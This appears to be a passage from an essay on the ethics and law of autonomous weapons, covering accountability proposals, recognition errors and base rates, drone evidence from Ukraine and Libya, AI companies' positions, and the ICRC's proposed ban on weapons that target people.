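Compensation is the part new law could most easily provide. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states borrow from tort law, which deals with accidents as well as deliberate wrongs. She would make states strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war caused by their autonomous weapons, so they would pay whether or not anyone was at fault. The families would not have to prove that the commander or the manufacturer had been careless, and armies would have a financial reason to prefer safer weapons.

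Matthias pointed out that societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for instance through taxes and insurance. This works reasonably well when the victims belong to the society that benefits from the machine, but the ambulance crew were on the other side. War torts would move the cost to the state that launched the weapon, which seems fairer.

States accepted something similar in a 1972 convention, which makes a state that launches a space object liable for any damage it does on the ground, regardless of fault. But satellites rarely hit anyone, whereas a state at war might expect frequent claims. The states with the most autonomous weapons would also have the most to lose by agreeing. Compensation would not meet Sparrow's demand either, because a government can pay for a death without anyone explaining it.

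### Signing in advance

An army could settle who will answer for a strike before it launches the weapon. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives that patients write in case they become unable to decide on their own treatment. Commanders would first get to know the weapon in trials and simulations, which would slow down fast engagements and speed up long patrols so that people could judge each action. Then, without time pressure, they would work out with experts what the weapon may do in situations that unfold too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. After an incident, lawyers could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed. Devitt leaves the specific legal requirements to be worked out for each weapon.

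A directive for the munition on the road might record the search area, the target profile, the expected traffic, the error rate and the names of the officers who had accepted it. Investigators could then much more easily prove recklessness or rule it out.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence department institute in Hawaii, makes a similar case for audit trails. It points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while AI systems can record the information they processed and the options they rejected. This is partly fair, but a log may show that a neural network classed the ambulance as a troop carrier without showing why, and the army may keep the log secret.

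The medical comparison fails in one respect, because patients sign directives about their own bodies, while a commander would be signing one about risks to strangers. Her signature would usefully show who made the decision, but it would have far less moral weight than a patient's consent.

### Accidents without autonomous weapons

Blame also disperses in large organisations when people choose the target and fire. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. US military investigators blamed human errors and equipment failures. They found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not consider this a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, such as reprimands,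 and none faced criminal charges.

Civilian law has sometimes adapted to this problem. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior manager was guilty. In 2007 the British Parliament passed an act that lets juries convict an organisation for the way its senior managers ran it. The act exempts combat operations, so juries still cannot use it to convict an organisation for deaths in combat, whether or not autonomous weapons were involved.

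Much of the gap therefore seems to come from weak institutions. Courts and governments could do more for the victims of blameless or collective mistakes, but have mostly chosen not to when the mistakes happen in war. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, also approaches the subject through collective responsibility and the design of institutions. Unpredictability makes the gap worse, even without a handover, because people can't properly answer for a risk they had no means of estimating. Sparrow thought a version of his problem arises when a pilot fires because a computer has wrongly identified a target.

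The handover itself makes one difference, which is that it can remove the person who would have been at fault. Suppose the red cross on the ambulance had been clean, and a gunner had fired without bothering to look for it. Investigators could question him, and his superiors could punish him. If the munition fails to detect the same red cross, there is no careless gunner, and unless somebody was careless earlier, the mistake is just part of the one-in-a-thousand error rate. Victims may lose little by this in practice, because armies prosecute so few people for careless strikes. They might even see more punishments if armies started blaming whichever officer launched the weapon, however little control she had over how well it worked.

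## Is the real problem how well the weapon performs?

If the munition had recognised the ambulance, the crew would have lived and nobody would be looking for someone to blame. On one view, such failures of performance are the whole problem with autonomous weapons. This view holds that a weapon should hit lawful targets with effects its users can foresee, and that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine picked the target. Ney's remark about human control lends some support to this view, as does Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's focus on acceptable risk.

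People who think it is wrong for any machine to decide to kill would object even to a weapon that performed perfectly. But nobody has built one, so how the imperfect ones fail matters a good deal.

### Reliability, predictability and explainability

Reliability is how consistently a weapon works as intended, so engineers can estimate it by counting failures in tests. Predictability is whether users can foresee what the weapon will do in the circumstances where they plan to use it. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) divides predictability into a narrow kind, knowing how the weapon works, and a broad kind, knowing what will result. Explainability is whether anyone can say why the software produced a particular output, such as classifying an ambulance as a troop carrier.

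An anti-personnel mine can be excellent by most of these standards. It may explode every time something above a certain weight presses on it, and anyone can explain why it went off. But the soldier who laid it can't foresee who will step on it, or when. The ICRC argues that users of munitions like the Harpy face the same problem, even if the munitions never attack the wrong kind of signal.

A neural network might classify vehicles correctly 999 times in 1,000 without anyone being able to say how. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) writes that people want military AI to do what they expect, for reasons they can understand. The reasons matter even when the software is reliable, because people often need to know them to tell when it will stop doing what they expect.

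In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so the software learned to identify wolves by the snow. The researchers showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and ten of them trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture the software relied on, only three did.

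ORF's *Managing Expectations* describes a programme on explainable AI that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in the same year. But an explanation is mainly useful to someone with time to read it. It could help an engineer reject a bad recogniser or an investigator work out what went wrong, but it can't help the people under a munition that has already started its dive.

### Why recognition fails

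Engineers usually train a recogniser on thousands of pictures that people have labelled. The software adjusts its settings until its answers mostly match the labels, using whatever visual features separate one group of pictures from another. Those features may have little to do with what makes a vehicle military, and if they change, the recogniser can fail on vehicles that any soldier would recognise.

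In 2024, Russian crews began covering tanks with large metal sheds to protect them from drones. A soldier who sees a shed moving across a field on tracks can work out what is underneath. A recogniser trained on pictures of ordinary tanks may not, because its training data included nothing similar. Mud, snow, smoke, battle damage or an unusual camera angle can cause similar errors. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists incomplete data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use among the common weaknesses of autonomous systems.

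Retraining the recognition software helps, but the enemy keeps adapting too. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the software needs a constant supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate. An army may be able to provide this on a front where it flies thousands of drones a day, but it would be harder in the first week of a war somewhere else.

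An enemy can also try to deceive an autonomous weapon. Researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign, and the kind of image-recognition software used in self-driving cars read it as a speed-limit sign. The ICRC observes that most people on a city street aren't trying to fool the car, whereas an army has to assume that its enemy is always trying to fool its weapons. But CSIS reports that recognition software can also see through some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye.

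Most deception is meant to make a weapon miss, but it can also put civilians at risk. A munition that fails to find its target may go on searching, and every extra vehicle it examines is another chance to make a mistake.

Testing can't remove this uncertainty. To be 95 per cent confident that a recogniser makes fewer than one error in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake, and the trials must resemble the battlefield. The ICRC points out that nobody can test every situation a complex system may encounter, or even know what proportion of them the tests have covered. Simulations allow more trials, but someone has to think of the difficult cases and reproduce them accurately. The software's own confidence score is a poor substitute for testing, because a recogniser that labels objects "94% pedestrian" may not be right 94 times in 100.

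Much of this applies to weapons that identify targets using machine learning, but not to the Harpy, which compares radar signals with a fixed library. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes separate rules for weapons that use modern AI, because they may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. The ICRC's definition, by contrast, covers both kinds of weapon.

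### One recogniser on two roads

Even a recogniser that performs exactly as tested can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. An invented example shows why.

Suppose an army fits autonomous weapons with a recogniser that detects 95 per cent of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. On a busy road with 20 enemy vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, it flags 19 enemy vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so about half its targets are civilian. On a quiet road with 20 enemy vehicles but only 200 civilian ones, it flags 19 enemy vehicles and 2 civilian ones.

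| Road | Enemy vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Enemy flagged | Civilian flagged | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 | 200 | 19 | 2 | 10% |
| Busy | 20 | 2,000 | 19 | 20 | 51% |

A manufacturer could truthfully tell the army that the recogniser correctly identifies 99 per cent of civilian vehicles. The army couldn't work out from that figure alone how many of its targets will be civilian, because that also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. Doctors have the same problem when they screen apparently healthy people for a rare disease with a good test and find that most of the positive results are wrong.

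The machine selects and attacks every target on both roads, so the handover is identical, but the risk to civilians is ten times higher on the busy road. A state that knew only that a weapon was autonomous would therefore know very little about how dangerous it was.

The example assumes that the recogniser's error rates stay the same, which is too favourable. A busy road probably has a greater variety of vehicles, including some that look military, so the false-alarm rate might well rise too. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, the recogniser would flag 60 civilian vehicles.

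### Area, time and surroundings

The arithmetic explains why so many proposals limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. If a commander restricts the search to a small area where scouts have seen the enemy, the recogniser examines fewer civilian vehicles but still examines most of the enemy ones.

A time limit has a similar effect. Suppose the 20 enemy vehicles are parked in a wood, and 200 civilian vehicles drive past every hour. If a weapon searches for one hour, the odds are the same as on the quiet road. If the same weapon searches for ten hours, 2,000 civilian vehicles pass, and the odds are the same as on the busy road.

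Where a weapon operates affects both how many civilians are nearby and how many mistakes it makes. The ICRC notes that air and deep water are simpler environments than land, which is partly why it was much easier for engineers to build a dependable autopilot than a self-driving car. Existing autonomous weapons tend to operate in simple environments. According to a SIPRI study that the ICRC cites, 49 weapon systems met its definition of autonomous by 2017. Most of them do much the same job as the Phalanx.

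The target profile matters too. In the invented example, engineers might make the recogniser stricter, so that it detected only 80 per cent of enemy vehicles but wrongly flagged just one civilian vehicle in 1,000. On the busy road it would then flag 16 enemy vehicles and 2 civilian ones. Compared with the original setting, the army would miss three more enemy vehicles and spare 18 more civilian ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a legal and moral judgement that people can make before launch.

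Spazian and colleagues conclude that weapons that carry out every step of a mission autonomously are probably neither feasible nor lawful, but that weapons with limited autonomy in specific tasks and conditions could be both.

However, these limits are hardest to accept where autonomy is most useful. Armies want drones that can operate alone when jamming or distance cuts them off from their pilots, often on long flights. A Ukrainian expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make the drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops. He thought operators would still be needed for some time, if only to bring the drone to the right area before it began to search.

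### Soldiers without fear

The argument for autonomous weapons requires only that they do better than soldiers, who are far from perfect. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010).

Arkin points out that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait to be sure of a target where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It feels no anger and doesn't want revenge for a dead friend. It also doesn't share the human tendency under stress to discount information that contradicts expectations, which he thinks contributed to the *Vincennes* shooting down the Iranian airliner. He adds that robots could combine more sources of information, and that one working alongside soldiers might report their crimes.

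He supports this with a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin concludes that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. He doesn't claim that they already can, and he has supported a moratorium until they meet that standard.

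The survey is a good reason not to compare machines with a flawless soldier. But Arkin's strongest point, about fear, is a weaker argument for autonomy than it first appears, because the pilot of a remote-controlled drone isn't in danger either, and can also let the drone be destroyed while waiting to see whether someone is armed. An army can get this benefit by taking soldiers out of danger while still letting them choose the targets.

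How much the other benefits matter depends on which mistakes cause the most harm. A machine that felt no anger might have prevented some of the abuses in the survey. It would have been less help at Kunduz, where the gunship's crew attacked a hospital they had mistaken for another building. A lack of fear also wouldn't help a machine tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.

The United States made the favourable case to the GGE in a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits. It listed munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better information about where civilians are, better estimates of an attack's effects, automated selection and engagement of targets, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. Most of these don't require a machine to select and attack targets. A commander could, for example, use software to find out where civilians were sheltering and then choose every target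 personally.

UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) likewise accepts that AI could offer new ways to reduce harm if armed forces develop and use it responsibly, but warns that poor or biased data may produce unpredictable results. The case for military AI is therefore broader than the case for autonomous weapons, and evidence for military AI does not always support autonomous weapons.

### Hitting what someone has chosen

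The war in Ukraine has produced the most evidence about how AI affects accuracy. Most of it concerns terminal guidance, software that takes over at the end of a flight. The pilot of a small attack drone finds a target through its camera and marks it. If jamming then breaks the radio link, the software keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it.

Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot who said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, CSIS found that automating the last part of the flight raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Armies could then send one or two drones at a target instead of eight or nine. One company charges $50 to $100 for a module that automates this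 part of the flight.

These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not controlled trials, and the size of the improvement depends on the initial hit rate. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit 30 to 50 per cent of their targets, with rates as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. An experienced unit might therefore gain much less than a new one. The technology also didn't work immediately. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Russia introduced a similar feature on its Lancet drone and then apparently gave it up.

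Still, the improvement is probably real, and it may help civilians, because a drone that misses a tank could hit them instead. But a person chose the target in all these attacks, so they don't hand the use of force to a machine in the sense that matters here. If anything, they show that armies can get much of AI's accuracy while people still select the targets.

A drone's hit rate measures how often it reaches whatever its pilot marked, so a high rate doesn't show that the hits are lawful either. If the pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry and the software guides the drone into it, that counts as a hit. To measure how many hits were lawful, researchers would have to find out what each drone struck, what its crew knew at the time and who else was nearby. Armies seldom publish this information, and the people best placed to check it are often on the other side of the front line.

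### Letting the drone choose

There is much less evidence about drones that select their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones still generally needed an operator to identify a target, or to retrain the software for new surroundings. Russia's V2U drone seems to be an exception. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator, which suggests they chose their targets after launch.

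Ukraine has tried this too. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said the country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea, and that its quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A developer described an experiment near Bakhmut in which drones lost contact with their operators, searched an area and attacked what they found. He said destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterwards, Sizov (2026) reports for InternetUA. McAuliffe notes doubts about whether these drones selected their targets or followed a program that set the targets in advance. Even if the drones did select them, we can learn little about their mistakes by counting wrecks afterwards, and there may have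 been few civilians there to hit.

In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya drone exploded in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks selected the exact point to hit. Investigators could read the list of objects because the drone's computer had no encryption. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building and never reached its target.

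The city's air-defence commander was right that "machines are making decisions to strike," but that doesn't explain the deaths very well. The drone may have recognised the propane tank correctly. It killed people because of a navigation failure: it flew into a wall. A cruise missile on a badly planned route might have hit the same wall. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station in a city, which could have been worse. People had already made the most important choice when they sent it there.

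Handing the use of force to a machine may still have played some part. A pilot with a working camera link might have seen the building, or the people sheltering below it, and turned the drone away. The drones in that attack sent no radio signals, so nobody could do this. But a pilot who wanted to hit the petrol station might have carried on.

Since then, people in Zaporizhzhia have put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. The sheeting may protect the tanks, but it might also send a drone looking for something else that resembles a propane tank.

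### What AI companies have said

Some companies that make advanced AI have also had to decide whether armies may use it in such weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It refused the two uses for different reasons.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to help the Pentagon improve it. He also said that without proper oversight the weapons could not exercise the judgement that trained soldiers show, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. This comes closer to an objection to handing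 force to machines, but it too would no longer apply if someone built the guardrails. He did not call autonomous weapons incompatible with democratic values, as he did mass domestic surveillance.

So Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, and by that logic it holds only until the weapons become reliable enough. Rosert and Sauer saw this weakness in arguments that rely on the failings of machines, and Amodei more or less says in his statement when he would change his mind.

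Other companies took different positions. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in the technology. A US official said OpenAI, Google and xAI had all been more willing than Anthropic to work with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said its agreement with the Pentagon included the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. That principle does not concern reliability, but it need not rule out handing the use of force to machines, because a commander can take responsibility for a weapon that selects its own targets.

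The Pentagon wanted to be able to use AI for any lawful purpose, and it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a judge in California found the designation "illegal and baseless", The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reported. A month later an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two cases concern different laws, and the California ruling appears to remain in force, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

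Like Anthropic's worry that Claude would attack when it shouldn't, the government's case was partly about predictability. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon uncertain how it could use the model and might disable military systems during an operation, when commanders needed them.

This dispute is weak evidence about the drones in Ukraine. Amodei was writing about frontier AI systems, large models that can answer questions and write software. The Molniya carried a type of small computer that sells for a few hundred dollars, running software trained to recognise particular objects. That software could be more or less reliable than Claude at the task, and only testing it would show which.

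### Where the uncertainty comes from

People who regard the handover as the central problem have a good reply. They can agree that predictability is what matters and argue that the handover takes it away. The ICRC considers every autonomous weapon unpredictable in the broad sense, for the reason Boulanin and colleagues gave: the user is uncertain because the weapon selects the target. Better engineering can make the Harpy more likely to recognise a radar, but the crew still won't know which radar it will find.

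This is right as a description of how such weapons work. It shows that the performance view is incomplete if it considers only reliability, because a weapon that never malfunctions can still surprise its user. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. Someone who cared only about performance could reach much the same conclusion from the difficulty of testing. However, the GGE's 2026 text no longer includes wording about predictability.

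But a crew can know that a weapon will hit a lawful target without knowing which one. If every ship in a stretch of sea is an enemy warship, civilians are not endangered because the crew doesn't know which ship the munition will strike. Choosing the target personally also leaves some uncertainty. A gunner knows which building he is aiming at, but his shell may drift, his map may be wrong or a family may have moved in that morning.

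If a soldier had to approve each attack, the soldier could reject the invented recogniser's false alarms, the 20 civilian vehicles it flagged on the busy road. When the machine attacks by itself, every false alarm becomes an attack. This harm requires both the recogniser's errors and the handover, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real cause.

How much difference the soldier would make depends partly on how carefully the soldier looks, since people who supervise machines make errors too. It also depends on how busy the road is. Even a soldier who caught every mistake could spare at most 20 civilian vehicles on the busy road and two on the quiet one.

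## Does it matter more that the target is a person?

The recogniser in the invented two-roads example only had to tell one kind of vehicle from another. Recognising a lawful human target is harder, because a person's status can change while they look much the same. An enemy tank that is a lawful target in the morning will almost certainly still be one in the afternoon, but an enemy soldier stops being a lawful target as soon as he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

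Some people therefore think weapons that look for objects, such as radars or warships, can be acceptable within limits, but weapons that look for people cannot. The ICRC and the British campaign group Article 36 both want to ban weapons that look for people and restrict the rest.

### A target profile for a person

To build a target profile, designers must choose something a sensor can measure as a proxy for the kind of thing they want to hit. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) points out that this proxy is always an approximation.

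Many anti-personnel mines use weight as a stand-in for the target. A mine might explode when anything heavier than 10 kilograms presses on it, whether that is a soldier, a child or a goat. An anti-vehicle mine may work in the same way but need 150 kilograms, so someone walking over it won't usually set it off.

Newer sensors can measure much more than weight. Article 36 gives a heat shape as an example of a profile that could match anybody, and biometric data as a way to narrow it. But both kinds of reading can match people the law protects.

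| What the sensor measures | What it may show | Who might match but be protected |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and body heat | There is a person here | Any civilian |
| Movement | The person is running, crawling or approaching | Someone fleeing, or coming over to surrender |
| A carried object | The object resembles a weapon | A farmer guarding his land with a rifle |
| Clothing | It resembles an enemy uniform | An army medic |
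| A face | This is probably a particular enemy commander | The same commander, lying wounded |

*Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019) argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a valid target, even if the weapon also took account of clothing, gestures, height and location. This goes a little far for a war between two uniformed armies, where an enemy uniform and a rifle are often all the evidence a soldier needs. It is more convincing for civil wars, where fighters may wear ordinary clothes and civilians may carry guns. Whether someone is taking part in the fighting can then depend on his reasons for acting, which no sensor measures.

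### Surrendering to a machine

Knowing that someone is an enemy soldier doesn't settle whether a weapon may attack him, because he may be surrendering or wounded. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down his rifle and one about to raise it to fire may produce similar sensor readings. A wounded man moving towards enemy lines for treatment could look like part of an attack.

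Engineers could program the weapon to hold its fire when a target's status is unclear. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, suggests in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that a machine might detect someone abandoning a weapon, but notes that an injured person may be unable to throw one away. Lying still is an even worse signal, because infantry also lie down when they are shot at. A weapon would therefore be of little use against infantry if it spared everyone on the ground, but it would kill the wounded if it ignored whether people were lying down.

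Human soldiers misread surrenders too, and an artillery crew may not see them at all. But a barrage eventually stops, and the survivors can then come out with their hands up. A drone that searches for people may find those survivors and attack them.

The law of war forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denial of quarter. The ICRC thinks that using weapons that can't recognise when people are surrendering or helpless could break this rule, depending on the circumstances, especially if an army used them in swarms. Nasu opposes a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons, but he agrees that knowingly using one that can't spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter.

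Nasu defends such weapons mainly by arguing that an army can use them where it expects no civilians and has taken every feasible precaution to keep civilians out. That would avoid most of the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters. Article 36 accepts that existing law might permit this, but notes that keeping civilians away does not protect soldiers who are surrendering or wounded.

Article 36 also worries about people who enter areas declared empty of civilians. Attackers are supposed to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. If armies get used to making such declarations, people found in these areas may in practice have to prove that they are not targets. Someone who missed the announcement, such as a shepherd, would struggle to prove this to a drone.

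### Reducing people to data

Part of Article 36's case against these weapons would apply even if they made no mistakes. Such a weapon attacks whatever produces a certain pattern of sensor readings, and Article 36 thinks this reduces people to data, whether they are soldiers or civilians. This is a form of the dignity argument, and artillery raises the same difficulty for it, because artillery crews may have no data at all about the individuals they kill.

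Article 36's concern about bias is more specific. In "signature strikes", American drones attacked groups of unidentified men because they showed characteristics that officials associated with terrorism. Article 36 argues that such categories fit the legal definitions badly and put civilian men of "military age" at particular risk. Some assessments of American drone strikes reportedly assumed that dead men of that age were combatants. Article 36 worries that if age and sex are enough to classify people after a strike, someone might also use them to select targets.

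Software can become biased without anyone intending it. Just as the classifier trained on wolves learned to rely on snow, one trained on pictures of fighters from a single ethnic group could learn to rely on that group's clothing. The law of war prohibits adverse distinctions based on race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. The advocacy group Article 36 considers distinctions based on sex especially hard to justify, because sex can't be taken off like a military badge.

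Signature strikes are strong evidence that targeting people by crude categories is dangerous. They are weak evidence against autonomous weapons, because people took part in every strike. An autonomous weapon would, however, remove the chance that an operator looks at a group of men who match the profile and notices that they are carrying a coffin.

### What the ICRC wants to ban

The ICRC set out its current reasons for a ban in its August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also expects that such weapons, once they exist, might spread to policing, where officers may use force only as a last resort. It warns that states or armed groups could acquire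 and misuse them, including for crime or terrorism.

The risk to people who are surrendering is the concern most closely tied to the target being a person. Police use is nearly as closely tied, since police have little use for a weapon designed to attack tanks. Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also expects autonomous weapons to reach law enforcement. Proliferation is a more general concern, because an armed group might also want to destroy vehicles or fuel depots. A treaty wouldn't stop a criminal gang from building its own weapon, but it might stop factories from making weapons that the gang could buy or steal.

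The proposed ban would cover autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person in some other way. Article 36 cites the ban on blinding lasers and the customary rule against using incendiary weapons on people as other precedents for treating people and objects differently.

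The ICRC would combine this ban with a rule that armed forces may use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets because of where they are, what the enemy intends to do with them, or how it is using them. A hill, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross and a hotel where they are sleeping can all be military objectives, but that status may be temporary.

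In the ICRC's example, an army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers and then returns it to ordinary service. The bus may look the same throughout, so if a crew added it to a target profile while it was carrying soldiers, a munition could still identify it as a target when it was carrying commuters.

Tanks and warships don't gain or lose legal protection from attack as easily as people do, and they are easier to recognise. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine, whereas a pickup truck full of fleeing civilians may look very much like one that soldiers have taken over.

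The rule would have a military disadvantage, because some armies fight largely from such trucks. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, recorded a shipment of more than 600 four-by-fours for use as "technicals", light trucks fitted with weapons. An army facing them might have to rely on people to choose which ones to attack. The rule also wouldn't prevent every mistake. The muddy ambulance on the road would still have resembled a troop carrier, which is a military objective by nature.

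### Tank crews, pilots and rifles

A munition that targets tanks would satisfy both of the ICRC's rules but would also kill the people inside. Article 36 acknowledges that its argument against profiling people does not apply to every weapon that harms them. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects looks weak on grounds of dignity, since nobody has considered the tank crew as individuals either.

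The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is easier to defend on practical grounds. Civilians rarely ride in enemy tanks, so recognising one is good evidence that the people inside are combatants. Because the munition targets the tank, the crew may also be able to save themselves by climbing out and getting away from it. An infantryman can't escape this way when he is the target.

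Defensive guns raise a similar problem. They mainly shoot at missiles, but Sari also counts military aircraft among the usual targets of existing systems. A fighter jet is a military objective by nature, so the proposed rules would let an automatic gun shoot it down with the pilot inside. Airliners don't fall into that category, but the distinction protects their passengers only if the sensors or a supervisor can recognise the plane in time.

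Manufacturers might also try to exploit the line between people and objects. The ICRC counts enemy weapons, including rifles, as military objectives by nature, so a company could claim that its drone targets rifles and hits the people holding them only incidentally. The proposed ban would probably cover that drone, because a rifle moving at shoulder height is a fairly good representation of a person. A profile for moving motorcycles is a harder case, because it nominally describes an object but in effect targets motorcyclists. The companion rule helps here, because an ordinary motorcycle isn't military by nature.

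Neither rule protects bystanders, such as a family living next to a radar. The ICRC's separate proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians would probably do more for them than the ban on targeting people.

### What happened in Libya

The Kargu-2 is the usual example of a drone that may already have hunted people on its own. In the spring of 2020, Turkish-backed forces of the Tripoli government were driving back those of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

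The panel found that Turkey had sent Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of the embargo. But its account of the fighting doesn't describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 selected a person, or say that anyone died in one. It says the retreating troops were attacked by drones "or" autonomous weapons, so ordinary remotely piloted drones might have carried out the attacks. The lack of a data link doesn't show that a weapon chose its own target, since drones in Ukraine can finish an attack without one after a pilot has marked the target. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests something more autonomous, but it describes a capability rather than a particular attack.

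Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) treated the case as unconfirmed, although it said the panel had implied that soldiers probably died. Some of the confusion came from the panel's reference to "significant casualties". The Verge took this to mean Haftar's troops, in an article that Rešlová reprints as teaching material in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In context, the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which are military objectives by nature.

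The Kargu-2's maker, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the account, but said Turkey could field such a capability, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. STM's own publicity said the drone used machine learning against targets including a "person". So the ICRC may be too late in hoping for a ban before anyone develops such weapons.

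The Verge interviewed two analysts who read the evidence differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London doubted that anyone knew whether the drones had operated autonomously, and noted that the fighting had also involved howitzers and long-range missiles. Kallenborn himself pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is choosing its targets.

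This would make a ban difficult to enforce. Investigators who recover a drone may be able to find out what it was looking for, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. But software that recognises people doesn't prove that the drone selected them, because a drone that only follows a person its pilot has marked might use similar software.

### A rival view or a narrower one?

The ICRC's proposal narrows the claim that handing the use of force to machines is the main source of risk. It would ban machines that choose which people to attack, but would allow a machine to choose among tanks or radars under strict conditions. A sniper's rifle would remain legal, as would a drone whose pilot chooses which person to kill. The narrower claim fits the history better than the broad one, since automated guns that shoot at missiles have caused little controversy.

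The argument from surrender supports this narrower claim well. A person can become protected within seconds by surrendering, and if nobody is watching at that moment, the surrender may go unseen. Both targeting a person and handing the use of force to a machine contribute to the danger.

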